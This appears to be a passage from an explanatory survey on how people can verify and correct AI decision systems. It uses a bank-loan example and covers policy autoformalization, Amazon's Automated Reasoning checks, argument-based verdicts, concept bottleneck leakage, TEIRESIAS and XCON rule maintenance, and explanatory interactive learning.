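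The last translation, from proof to prose, can introduce errors even when every earlier step is correct. Suppose another applicant defaulted two years ago and the solver correctly refuses him for that reason alone. The letter lists both the default and his irregular income as reasons. He spends a month collecting payslips, applies again, and is refused again. If he appeals instead, a loan officer may confirm that his income is irregular and never look at the default. The letter has the same fault as the free-text reasons that models give for their own decisions, but here the bank can check each reason against the proof. It could also avoid the problem by using a template, though the prose would be stiffer.

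### How often translation fails

A grammatical formula can still mean the wrong thing, so counting the formulas that software accepts is a poor measure of success. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) measured how often this happens when mathematical statements are translated into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean accepted 87.2% of the statements produced by the paper's own agent, but only 57.7% of all its statements were both accepted and correct in meaning. Across eight systems, the gap between these two rates ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points.

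A language model did the grading, and its mistakes account for some of the gap. Human labelers attributed 23.8 points of the agent's 29.5-point gap to real translation errors. For two models released after the grader, a review classed only 4 of 54 rejections as translation errors, which suggests that newer models translate better than their raw scores imply.

Law is closer to a bank's policy than mathematics is, and legal rules rarely come with a correct formula against which to check a translation into logic. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested a way to check translations without one, using 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A model translates a rule into logic, translates the logic back into English without seeing the original, and then translates that English into logic again. A solver checks whether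 the two formulas are equivalent.

On the first pass, the lowest result was for Claude Opus 4.6 on the traffic rules, where the two formulas were equivalent for 44.7% of rules, and the highest was for GPT-5.2 on the wildlife rules, at 67.1%. The mismatches overstate the errors in the first formula, since any of the three translations can cause one. One of the researchers read 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing the solver's result, judged 21 faithful, and found the other four mostly right with one detail wrong, such as a bound, a qualifier or a scope. A missing five-year limit would presumably count as one such detail, and it is enough to make the bank refuse people it meant to accept.

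When the formulas differ, a model can work out which translation failed and redo the work from there. This raised agreement to between 79% and 86% when one model did everything, and to 91% and 95% when Claude diagnosed GPT-5.2's mistakes. Repair failed on some rules, including those with exceptions. The model that translated the logic into English restated the exception as a positive rule, and the next translation inverted the meaning. A model that writes letters from proofs also turns logic into English, so it could make the same mistake.

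The solver cannot detect an error that both formulas share. If the first formula omits the five-year limit, the English version will exclude applicants who have ever defaulted, the second formula will do the same, and the formulas will match. An officer who compares the English version with the policy would quickly see the difference, so that version may be the method's most useful output for her.

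### Choosing between rival formulas

Voting among several translations has a similar weakness. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) gives an example from Amazon's cloud services, a rule that all methods in a component must have logging enabled. A model wrote ten formulas for this rule. The largest group, with four formulas, accepted a component with no methods, because a rule about "all methods" is trivially satisfied when there are none. A group of three required at least one method. Amazon treats a component with no logging as a violation, so the largest group was wrong.

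Their alternative orders the formulas from strictest to most lenient and considers one step at a time. For the loan policy, the candidates might be "no default ever", "no default in five years" and "no default in one year". Moving from the first to the second would admit people whose only defaults are more than five years old. A language model reads the policy and answers whether those people qualify. They do, so the search moves to the next step, which would admit people who defaulted between one and five years ago. They don't qualify, so the search stops at "no default in five years".

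The experiment covered 64 security rules. For 44 of them, all the candidate formulas were equivalent. On the other 20, majority voting chose a formula that let violations through in five cases, and asking a model to pick the most consistent candidate did so in two. The stepwise search never chose such a formula, and it matched an expert's choice in 18 of the 20. On another 152 rules, the researchers found at least three unsafe choices. The same model wrote the candidates and answered the questions, so it could misread a rule the same way both times.

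"Safe" here means that the chosen formula accepts nothing the original rule forbids, so "no default ever" is a safe version of the loan policy. It protects the bank from bad loans but does not help the woman with the old default. Acar and Goldweber also search for conditions that everyone the rule accepts must meet. A bank could use both results by approving applicants who pass the strict formula, refusing those who fail the lenient one, and sending everyone in between to an officer. The method also produces a formula that describes the cases in between. In the logging example, it reduces the dispute to whether a component with no methods complies, which a person can decide.

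### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a system of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, to companies whose chatbots answer questions about their policies. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the design, and a later version of the paper (An, Bayless and colleagues) reports fuller results. The solver checks whether an answer the chatbot has already given follows from the policy, but does not make the decision itself.

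The first part of the system formalises the policy. It splits the document into passages, has a language model write variables and rules for each, and merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. Experts can then review the result using software that flags contradictory rules and unused variables and displays each rule in "if … then …" English. The software builds this English from templates, so that no language model can embellish it. Experts can also write test questions with the answers they expect, or have the solver generate test cases from the formal policy.

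The second part checks each answer. Three language models separately translate the question and answer into a premise P and a conclusion C. A translation's confidence is the share of the three translations that logically imply "if P, then C" without contradicting P, and by default the system requires all three to do so. The solver then tests the claim against the formal policy. It returns "valid" if C must be true given P, "invalid" if C must be false, "impossible" if P contradicts the policy, and "satisfiable" if C could be either true or false.

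One example concerns a senior with $35.40 who wants to visit a park in the low season, when admission costs $37.50. With the 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax, she would pay $35.75, so a chatbot tells her she can't afford it. But the policy also lets her buy $15 of credit for $9, which lowers her discount to 25% but brings the total down to $35.34. The system labels the chatbot's answer "satisfiable" and displays one scenario with credit and one without. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 classified the answer as valid.

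The main test ran each of 563 question-and-answer pairs three times, using formal policies that nobody had reviewed. The comparison below includes the researchers' own runs of LINC and Logic-LM. Soundness is the share of all decisions that were not wrongful approvals, and recall is the share of valid answers that the system approved.

| System | Soundness | Recall | Wrongful approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
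| Amazon, all three translations agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 10 |
| Amazon, two of three agree | 99.2% | 16.9% | 14 |
| Amazon, single translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 27 |
| Three language models as judges, unanimous | 98.2% | 32.4% | 30 |
| LINC | 99.9% | 6.6% | 1 |
| Logic-LM | 98.0% | 18.6% | 33 |

The definition of soundness favors cautious systems, as An and colleagues acknowledge. A program that approved nothing would score 100%. A customer who receives an approved answer needs to know how often approvals are wrong. With all three translations required, Amazon's system approved 179 answers and was wrong about ten of them, or roughly one in 18.

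Requiring agreement also improved accuracy less than the soundness column suggests. With a single translation, the system approved 344 answers, 27 of them wrongly. With agreement required, it approved 179, 10 of them wrongly. At the single-translation error rate, 179 approvals would include about 14 mistakes, so most of the drop from 27 to 10 came from approving fewer answers.

The researchers defend the trade-off by arguing that withholding approval is not a failure, because the chatbot can revise its answer or pass the question to a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers rated valid from 9% to 46%. However, the same checker rated the answers, so part of the gain may come from answers that suit it.

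In a case study of Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of human review of the policy raised soundness from 96.8% to 100% and recall from 25% to 45.5%. The reviewers ran some of the 62 test questions while they worked and held out only about a third, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions.

Some of the faults the reviewers fixed were ambiguities in the policy itself, which no translator could have resolved. The policy offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours, for example, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who flew anyway can claim it. Other faults came from the formalisation. One rule denied refunds to anyone who missed a flight that operated, and another granted them to anyone denied boarding. When asked about a passenger who had been denied boarding on a flight that operated, the system returned "impossible" with both rules attached, and the reviewers could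 see that the first rule needed an exception.

Solvers can also find faults in the policy text itself. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a set of 64 requirements. One applied when venous pressure fell below a limit, but another required the pressure to stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit, so the first could never apply.

The loan policy's missing time limit would be harder to catch. All three translators use the formal policy's vocabulary. If it has only "prior default", they will agree on a premise with no date, and the solver will certify the wrongful refusal as valid. Generated tests wouldn't help much, because they vary only facts that have variables in the formal policy. A person would have to notice the omission in the English display or think to test an applicant whose default was eight years old. An and colleagues list implicit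 time limits among the things their system can formalise wrongly. The bank's policy stated its limit explicitly, so a careful reviewer has a fair chance of finding the error.

### Verdicts computed from arguments

Many decisions require weighing considerations on each side because no rule settles them. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a strength between 0 and 1. A fixed formula then computes the verdict.

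The formula first combines the arguments on each side. Arguments with strengths v₁ to vₙ have a joint strength of

1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ),

so two supporting arguments of 0.6 and 0.5 together count as 0.8. Let v₀ be the claim's starting score, s the joint strength of its support and t the joint strength of the attacks on it. The final score is

v₀ + (1 − v₀)(s − t) if support is at least as strong, and
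v₀ − v₀(t − s) if the attacks are stronger.

The system accepts the claim if the final score is above 0.5.

Suppose the claim that a loan applicant will repay starts with a score of 0.5. The model supports the claim with her nine years in one job, weighted 0.6, and attacks it with her earlier default, weighted 0.9. The attack outweighs the support by 0.3, so the score falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35, and the bank refuses the loan. An officer who thinks an eight-year-old default deserves less weight lowers the 0.9 to 0.5. The support now outweighs the attack by 0.1, so the score becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the bank approves the loan. Freedman and colleagues show a real case in which the same change, from 0.9 to 0.5, corrected a wrong verdict.

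The officer could also leave the 0.9 unchanged and add a counterargument. If she enters "the default is eight years old" with a strength of 0.6, the default's strength falls to 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the applicant's score rises to 0.62. This has the advantage of recording her reason.

Freedman and colleagues prove that strengthening an argument for a claim cannot lower the claim's score, and strengthening an argument against it cannot raise the score. Prompting an ordinary chatbot offers no such guarantee. The guarantee covers only the direction of the effect, though, and a change may have no effect at all. If one attacking argument has a strength of 1, the combined attack is 1 regardless of the others, so weakening the others doesn't change the score. Freedman and colleagues also discuss another formula that satisfies a stricter version of the property.

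The formula doesn't show where the arguments and their strengths come from. The same kind of model writes and scores the arguments, and either step can reflect something that appears in none of them. If the applicant's postcode led the model to rate her default at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the officer sees a strong argument about a default. The officer can change the number, but the display doesn't show why it was high, and the model may well do the same to the next applicant from that postcode.

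The accuracy results suggest that a good deal depends on such unexplained numbers. The researchers set the claim's starting score in two ways. They either fixed it at 0.5, so that only the arguments affected the result, or used the model's stated confidence in the claim, for which it gave no argument. On medical claims, half of them true, GPT-4o with one argument on each side was right 74% of the time with the fixed score and 83% with its own, close to the 85% it achieved by simply answering the question. Most of the smaller models also did worse with the fixed score.

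## Correcting a fact in one case

In the argument-weighing system and the loan engine, a fixed formula or a written rule computes the decision, so a correction can't push it the wrong way. But many systems also learn this last step from data, so no written rule guarantees how a correction will affect the decision.

### Named facts between two learned parts

Koh and colleagues proposed the best-known design of this kind, the concept bottleneck model, in 2020. A network first turns the input into a value for each concept on a fixed list. A second part, the decision layer, computes the answer from those values. Developers train both parts on examples that people have labelled with both the concepts and the answer. A common test is to identify which of 200 species a photographed bird belongs to, using concepts such as "black wings".

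*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes how people can intervene in such a model. If the network has wrongly reported black wings, a person overwrites that value and the software runs the decision layer again. A person can also intervene by giving the model a hint. For example, a radiologist could enter "bone spurs" before the model processes an X-ray.

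Suppose the bank replaces its lending rule with a decision layer that has learned to compute 2 × stable job − 3 × prior default and approves any applicant who scores above 1. An applicant with 0.9 for stable job and 0.2 for prior default scores 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2 and gets the loan. If an officer finds a default in the file and changes the 0.2 to 1, the score drops to −1.2 and the system refuses the loan, as she would expect.

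In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured how corrections affect accuracy. One of their models judges whether a celebrity is smiling from seven facial attributes, such as high cheekbones. It was right 80.9% of the time without corrections and about 84.5% with all seven attributes corrected. But on a task with pictures of clothes and bags, the accuracy of an ordinary concept bottleneck model fell from 91.2% to about 60% as more of its concepts were replaced with the true values.

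Software, rather than people, made these corrections by choosing concepts at random and copying their true values from the datasets' labels. Researchers commonly simulate corrections this way, so their figures measure the effect of corrections that are always right. A bank can't expect that accuracy from officers with a queue of files to review.

### Values that carry more than their names say

The clothing model lost accuracy because of leakage, the extra information that a concept's value can carry beyond its name. Its concepts were coarse. "Tops", for instance, covered T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, so knowing only that a picture showed a top would leave a guess among the three. The model did far better than guessing would allow, so its concept values must have carried finer detail. Replacing them with the true values, each a plain yes or no, removed that detail.

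*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) illustrates leakage with a model that judges whether a photograph shows a man. The concept "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model recognise men. With leakage, unlike a reasoning shortcut, the concept may still be right in nearly every case. The value of "young" can be above 0.5 for almost all young people and below 0.5 for almost everyone else, while the exact value also depends on the team name.

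Training both parts of the model together can encourage this, because it favours any concept value that improves the final answer, whatever the concept is called. If developers instead train the decision layer separately on the true labels, the network's graded values aren't part of its training, so it can't learn to use the information they carry. This usually reduces leakage, but it also lowers accuracy.

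A true correction can then spoil a decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the decision layer adds the values of "young" and "necktie" and answers "man" if the total is above 0.8. The network usually gives young people 0.6 for "young", but gives 0.9 when it detects a team name. A fifty-year-old man in a basketball shirt with a team name on it gets 0.9 for "young" and 0 for "necktie". The total is 0.9, so the model correctly answers "man" despite getting his age wrong.

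An overseer notices the error and changes "young" from 0.9 to 0. The total drops to 0, and the model now answers "woman". Her correction was accurate, but the 0.9 she overwrote was also the only sign of the basketball shirt that the decision layer received.

Even confirming a correct value can make the model's answer wrong. A young woman with no team name on her clothes gets 0.6, and the model correctly answers "woman". If the overseer agrees that she is young and enters 1, the total rises above 0.8 and the answer changes to "man". To avoid such extreme inputs, Kalampalikis and colleagues set corrected values to the 5th or 95th percentile of the model's usual outputs. In this example the 95th percentile might well be 0.9, which would still give the wrong answer.

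### Measuring leakage

Kalampalikis and colleagues measure leakage by comparing the model's accuracy with the best accuracy that anyone could get from the true concepts:

leakage = max(accuracy with predicted concepts − best accuracy with true concepts, 0).

Suppose the bank's model makes the right decision for 88% of applicants, but the best possible use of the true facts would be right for only 80%. The leakage is then 8 percentage points, so out of 1,000 applicants, the model gets at least 80 right by using information that the named facts don't contain. For the clothes, the model's accuracy was 91.2% and the best possible accuracy from the true facts was 60%, so the leakage was 31.2 points. The concept values were right 96.7% of the time, so checking them against labels would have revealed almost nothing.

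A score of zero is weak evidence that a model doesn't leak. Leakage might add 8 points to the bank's accuracy while misread facts subtract 10, and the accuracy would stay below the ceiling. The measure also can't detect leakage if the true concepts determine every answer, because no model can exceed a ceiling of 100%. The bird task that Kalampalikis and colleagues used has this problem.

Debole and colleagues avoid it by ranking the concepts from least to most related to the answer and starting with the least related. They train one simple classifier on the model's values for the first few concepts and another on the true labels for the same concepts. They repeat this with more and more concepts and average the gaps in the model's favour. True labels for "young" would hardly help to tell men from women, so if the model's values for "young" help a lot, they must contain other information.

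Another measure assigns leakage to individual concepts. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, compute

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

where ĉ is the model's value for a concept, c is the true value and y is the answer. I is the information that one quantity gives about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. If half the photographs show men, H(y) is 1 bit. If the true age label gives 0.02 bits about the answer and the model's value gives 0.32, the leakage is 0.3. Moreau and colleagues measure leakage between concepts in a similar way, as when the value for "stable job" also reveals whether the applicant has defaulted.

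None of these measures distinguishes useful information from improper information. If the bank's value for "stable job" also contains information about the applicant's postcode, and past decisions depended on postcodes, correcting the value may lower the model's agreement with those decisions. That drop would count as harm in the researchers' figures, but the bank might welcome it.

### Whether to remove it

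Many researchers treat leakage as a defect. They argue that it makes corrections unpredictable, stops readers from following the model's reasoning from its concepts, and lets the model use improper signals. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) try to reduce leakage by penalizing the information that concept values carry about the picture during training, while rewarding information about the answer. Moreau and colleagues add their leakage measure directly to the training objective.

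In tests by Galliamov and colleagues, software corrected groups of related concepts in random order. Models with the penalty improved steadily as the software corrected more groups, while ordinary models with graded values and joint training had pronounced dips partway through. On the bird photographs, the penalty reduced the leakage score of a model with graded values and joint training from 4.7 to about 2, and the model's accuracy without corrections rose slightly, from 70.8% to 72.7%.

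The size of the benefit from corrections is less clear. Averaged over the full sequence of corrections, accuracy on the birds was 54.4% without the penalty and 65.6% with one version of it. Both averages are below the accuracy the paper reports for the same kinds of model with no corrections, which doesn't fit with accuracy rising steadily as corrections are made. The averages still suggest that the penalty helps, but their levels are hard to interpret.

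Espinosa Zarlenga argues that removing all leakage is the wrong goal, because most lists of concepts are incomplete. A model that recognises reptiles needs information about scales, and if "scales" isn't on the list, it must get that information some other way or make more mistakes. Galliamov and colleagues' results support the link between missing concepts and leakage. When they removed the most informative half of the bird concepts, the leakage score rose to 16.3, and the penalty reduced it only to about 13.

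In Espinosa Zarlenga's main experiment, the models had only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. A model designed to prevent leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A second model, which could also pass information through 500 unnamed values, identified 73.3%. The two models recognised the named concepts almost equally well, but the second gained more from simulated corrections.

According to Espinosa Zarlenga, this leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the unnamed part carries whatever the picture reveals about the answer that the named concepts miss. The second, localisation, is that a correction overwrites the information a named concept contributes. To encourage both, developers penalise the model during training for mistakes it makes after software has corrected every concept. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that without this training, some models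 with leakage hardly responded to corrections.

With the extra training, the decision layer also weighted the named concepts much as the model without leakage did. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five most heavily weighted values in the second model with those in the model without leakage. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as between two models without leakage that differed only in their random starting point. Without the extra training, 2 matched.

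This is good evidence that leakage and effective corrections can coexist. It is less useful to an overseer who wants to know why a decision was made, since much of the second model's extra accuracy comes from values that have no names. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage would explain no more and would also be less accurate. That is a fair reply when the task is identifying birds, but a bank might rather lose accuracy than decide loans on grounds its officers can't read. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leaked information can serve as an improper shortcut but regards this as a problem for neural networks in general, though the bank would still have to deal with it.

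Part of the dispute is over what counts as leakage. Kalampalikis and colleagues say they prevent leakage by letting designers specify which concepts may affect which answers. On the clothing data, this eliminated the measured leakage but reduced accuracy to 57.1%. They then added a separate channel for information the concepts lacked, and accuracy rose to 92.4%. Espinosa Zarlenga would call that channel leakage, but Kalampalikis and colleagues don't, because the information is no longer encoded under a concept's name.

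One advantage of a separate channel is that corrections don't overwrite it. But if the model relies too heavily on the channel, corrections have no effect. Kalampalikis and colleagues therefore switch the channel off at random during training, which pushes the model to use the concepts when it can. Their models gained more from corrections when they relied more on concepts.

### When an overseer corrects only some of the facts

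Espinosa Zarlenga's training method prepares a model for the case where someone has corrected every concept, but an officer with 50 facts in front of her will probably correct two or three. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, later studied such partial corrections in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026).

They first prove that a true correction can do any amount of damage even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. A system that sets credit limits can illustrate their construction. Suppose a stable job is worth 1,000 euros of credit and a guarantor is worth another 3,000. "Stable job" is a named concept, but "guarantor" isn't, so the network has to pass information about the guarantor through an unnamed value. This value records whether the applicant's answers on the two points match, and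 the decision layer combines it with the reported job to work out whether there is a guarantor.

An applicant has both a stable job and a guarantor, so her limit should be 4,000 euros. The network misclassifies her job as unstable and records that the two answers differ.

| | Stable job? | Unnamed value | Guarantor, as worked out | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | No | Different | Yes | 3,000 |
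| After the correction | Yes | Different | No | 1,000 |

Before the correction, the limit was 1,000 euros too low. The officer corrects the job, but the unnamed value is still "different", so the decision layer now computes the limit as if there were no guarantor, which makes it 3,000 euros too low. In thousands of euros, the squared error rises from 1 to 9. If the network misreads one job in 20 and officers correct every mistake, the average squared error rises from 0.05 to 0.45. The correction would add even more error if the guarantor were more valuable.

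The proof shows that such harm is possible, but not that networks often learn to store information in this odd way. It also weakens the case for benign leakage less than it may seem to. Espinosa Zarlenga had already said that the two conditions can't guarantee useful corrections by themselves, because the result also depends on how the decision layer uses the values.

The experiments are a more serious challenge because they test the training method itself. Verghese and colleagues made 80 lists of 50 bird concepts and trained three models on each. Software then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. After each correction, the researchers checked whether the model's average loss, a measure of error that also reflects its confidence, was higher than before any corrections.

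With Espinosa Zarlenga's method, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the loss slightly on average, whereas without it the same corrections increased the loss. But 91.2% of the orders still had at least one point where the corrections so far had made the model worse. Verghese and colleagues then added a second penalty, which applies whenever correcting one more concept increases the loss, and this reduced the share to 51.4%. All three kinds of model identified about 78% of the birds correctly without corrections, so the extra training had little effect on accuracy.

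These percentages make the problem look worse than it was on average. Each order has 49 points at which some but not all of the concepts are corrected, and one bad point is enough to count. The average loss at the worst point was only 0.0054 above its starting level, and the second penalty reduced that increase to 0.0004. The figures don't show how many answers changed from right to wrong. However, an average over many birds can hide large increases in loss for a few of them, which matters when an officer decides about one applicant at a time.

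Longer lists of concepts should help, since corrections tended to do more harm in models whose concepts left more of the answer unexplained. They may not remove the problem entirely, because correcting one fact can create a combination that was absent from the decision layer's training data. If an officer changes an applicant's status to "unemployed" but leaves his monthly salary at 3,000 euros, the decision layer has little basis for a sensible answer. Researchers who use the bird photographs often correct related concepts together for this reason, and the bank's software could prompt officers to do the same.

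### Testing corrections in both directions

Given this evidence, the bank needs to know whether a system's decisions respond properly to the kinds of corrections its officers will make, and it shouldn't approve or reject the system because of its leakage score alone. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) tested responses by replacing concept values with true ones and, separately, with false ones. If a model bases its decisions on the named concepts, true values should make it more accurate and false values less accurate.

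The false values matter because a system that ignores its concepts would look robust if the bank tried only true ones. No correction would make its decisions worse or better. On the birds, a model that represents each concept by a list of numbers gained less from true values than an ordinary concept bottleneck model. It also lost less from false values than a model that Huang and colleagues had trained to keep the evidence for each concept together. They suggest that the list-based model's decisions partly bypass the named concepts. They trained each model only once and don't claim that the test measures leakage directly.

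The bank could start with 200 old files whose facts officers have established. For each file, an officer would change one or two facts and write down what the decision should be if the changed facts were true. The bank needs these expected decisions because some changes should have no effect. For example, an applicant with a recent default should be refused whether or not his job is stable. The bank would then enter the same changes in the system, leave its other values alone, and compare its decisions with the officers'. If the changes should have reversed 80 decisions but reversed only ten, the system is basing most of its decisions on something other than the facts on the screen.

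A system that passes this test may still report wrong facts. Espinosa Zarlenga trained one network to respond properly when software inserted true concept values, but never trained it to report those concepts itself. It responded well to corrections, but its own values predicted the concepts much less accurately than those of the models trained to report them. The bank would therefore also have to check the reported facts against the files.

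## Changing a rule for later cases

When an officer corrects a fact in one file, only that applicant benefits. If the mistake came from a rule, the system will repeat it for every later applicant with the same facts until somebody changes the rule. The argument's fourth premise is that people can change such rules and that later decisions will then come out as they intended.

### From a wrong diagnosis to a missing rule

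In the 1970s, Randall Davis built TEIRESIAS, a program that let doctors correct MYCIN's rules without a programmer's help. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) reproduces a session about a patient with bacteria in the blood. The doctor rejects one of the two bacteria MYCIN named, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, and lists two others it should have named.

TEIRESIAS starts with the wrong answer and displays Rule 184, which produced it. The rule treats a certain shape, stain and response to oxygen as weak evidence for *Pseudomonas* when the organism's category is unknown. The doctor accepts the rule but replies that the category should have been known, because the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. TEIRESIAS then displays the two rules that could have reached that conclusion and marks the clause that failed in each. One rule applies only if the stain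 result is unknown, and the other only if the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor judges both rules correct and agrees that neither should have applied. MYCIN must therefore lack a rule, so TEIRESIAS prompts the doctor for one that would place this patient's organism in the family.

An auditor who checked MYCIN's rules one by one would have missed this error, because every rule involved was correct. The doctor found the gap by following the explanation of one wrong answer.

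The doctor then types a new rule in English, Rule 383, under which a primary infection of the blood and a sample from a normally sterile site are together strong evidence for Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS interprets the text word by word and produces four clauses instead of two. One of the extra clauses requires that the patient caught the infection in hospital. That condition had just failed for this patient, so the misread rule would not have applied to the case it was written for. The doctor notices because TEIRESIAS displays its interpretation and prompts him to confirm it, and he corrects the clauses in an editor.

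The session is a demonstration rather than a test. Davis created the error himself by deleting a rule, which he chose because restoring it would show many of TEIRESIAS's abilities. He also assumed that the program applying the rules worked correctly and that the doctor understood roughly how it did so. The session shows that an expert can use an explanation to repair an error, but not how often experts would succeed with errors that nobody had planted.

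TEIRESIAS can check that a new rule solves the problem at hand, but the repair also affects later cases. Rule 184 applies only when the category is unknown, so Rule 383 stops it from applying to any later patient with the same kind of infection and sample. If one of those patients does have *Pseudomonas*, MYCIN will have one less piece of evidence for it. The two rules don't mention each other, so a doctor who read only Rule 383 would not foresee this effect.

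### Thousands of readable rules

People can manage side effects like this when they can keep the relevant rules in mind. The best-known case where they no longer could is XCON, first called R1, which configured computers for their manufacturer, Digital Equipment Corporation. McDermott explains in *The Formative Years* that the program took a customer's order, added or substituted parts until the order was complete and consistent, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. Digital had used it regularly since January 1980.

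Soloway and colleagues (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is about a dozen rules every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change. Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing XCON's successor in it, mainly to make maintenance easier.

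XCON is mixed evidence for the fourth premise. Its maintainers changed rules on a huge scale for years, and the system kept working. But the work got harder even though the rules were explicit throughout. Yen, Juang and MacGregor, in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, blame such trouble in large systems on rules whose function is poorly specified. As with MYCIN's tetracycline rule, the text of such a rule doesn't include its purpose, so a maintainer can't tell whether a change elsewhere will defeat that purpose.

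The bank could run into this with its small-loans edit, which says that a prior default no longer bars loans under 1,000 euros. Suppose an older rule raises the credit limit to 5,000 euros for anyone who has repaid on time for six months. Its author didn't consider defaults, because nobody with a default could borrow at the time. After the edit, an applicant with a default can borrow 500 euros, repay on time for six months and then borrow 5,000. Both rules are easy to read and the engine executes both correctly, but nobody at the bank decided to lend 5,000 euros to people with a default.

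Yen and colleagues propose separating a rule's function from the details of how it works, an idea from object-oriented programming. *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement* (1985) describes another remedy, which is to store the beliefs that support each rule. When the system fails, a program can search those beliefs for the faulty one and repair the rule. The credit-limit rule would then carry a note that borrowers have no prior default, and the bank's software could flag the note as soon as someone edited the lending rule. Such a note helps only if the author thinks to write it, and people rarely write down assumptions that seem obvious to them, as this one did to the rule's author.

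Rules can also become wrong when nobody edits them, because the law changes. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, point out that legislators amend and repeal laws at irregular and unpredictable intervals, so systems built on legal rules need constant revision. They report that this had limited the practical use of such systems. A bank's lending rules also depend on the law, so they will gradually become unlawful if staff are afraid to edit them.

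### Feedback as a training penalty

When a system has learned its decision layer from data, overseers have no written rule to edit, but they can use explanatory interactive learning to change later decisions. A person reads the explanation of a decision and marks which facts should and should not have counted. Further training then pushes the network towards explanations that match those marks.

Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, tried this on pictures of geometric objects. One network lists each object's shape, size, colour, material and position, and another, the classifier, uses the list to classify the picture. A separate method estimates how much each listed attribute contributed to the result, and these estimates serve as the explanation. The classifier contains no explicit rules, so the system is closer to a concept bottleneck model than to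 the bank's loan engine, although the paper calls it neuro-symbolic.

The researchers made a data set, CLEVR-Hans3, in which some features identify a class in the training pictures but not in the test pictures. It is named partly after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around him. Pictures in class 1 contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is grey in every training picture but can be any colour in the test pictures, so a classifier that relies on grey will do very well in training and badly in the test. Class 2 has a similar misleading feature, the material of a small sphere, and class 3 has none.

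For each picture i and attribute d, let A be 1 if the user says that the attribute should count and 0 if not. Let ê be the importance that the explanation gives it. With N pictures, training then minimises

ordinary error + λ · (1/N) · Σᵢ Σ_d (A_id − ê_id)²,

where λ sets the weight of the feedback. If the explanation gives "grey" an importance of 0.9 and the user has marked it 0, the squared difference is 0.81. Reducing the importance to 0.1 shrinks that to 0.01.

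The comparison below gives average accuracy over five training runs. The image network classifies pictures without a list of objects, and its simulated users marked regions of the picture instead of attributes.

| System | Accuracy with the traps | Accuracy without the traps |
|---|---|---|
| Image network, no feedback | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| Image network, feedback on regions | 99.7% | 70.8% |
| Reader and classifier, no feedback | 98.6% | 81.7% |
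| Reader and classifier, feedback on attributes | 100.0% | 91.3% |

Feedback on image regions hardly helped, because a cube's shape and colour occupy the same pixels, so a user cannot point at one without the other. Named attributes let people state the correction they want, which is an advantage over a network without them.

Stammer and colleagues also tried a single rule for all pictures, "never use grey". They used a different penalty, which penalizes the classifier if its output is sensitive to the banned attribute. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy across all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%.

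These figures imply that accuracy fell in classes 2 and 3. The overall figure is a balanced accuracy, normally the average of the accuracies for each class, so those two classes must have averaged about 96% before the order and 83% after it. Of the 2,250 test pictures, the classifier got about 229 more right in class 1 and about 194 fewer right in the other two. Results varied a lot between runs, so the exact loss is uncertain. An overseer who tested the order only on pictures like those that had prompted it would have missed the loss and thought the order a great success.

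The larger gain, to 91.3%, came when software simulated a user and supplied the correct class rules for the training pictures. Someone who knew those rules could have written them down for an engine to execute, without training a classifier. Real overseers would more often know only that one thing was wrong, as in the order about grey, and that kind of feedback achieved much less overall.

The researchers also assumed that the reader, which they had trained on pictures with labelled objects, was nearly perfect. When they gave the classifier the true list of objects instead of the reader's output, its test accuracy with feedback was close to 100%, so most of the remaining errors probably came from misread objects. A reasoning shortcut in the reader would be a bigger problem. If the reader labelled every large cube "grey", for example, banning "grey" would also hide the cubes that the classifier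 needs.

### Edits that bind and edits that influence

Rule 383 and the order about grey change later decisions in different ways. Marra and colleagues distinguish between enforcing compliance and encouraging it, and the same distinction applies to an overseer's edits. An edit binds the system if the system executes the changed rule in every later case the rule covers, and influences the system if it only makes training favour the behaviour the overseer wants.

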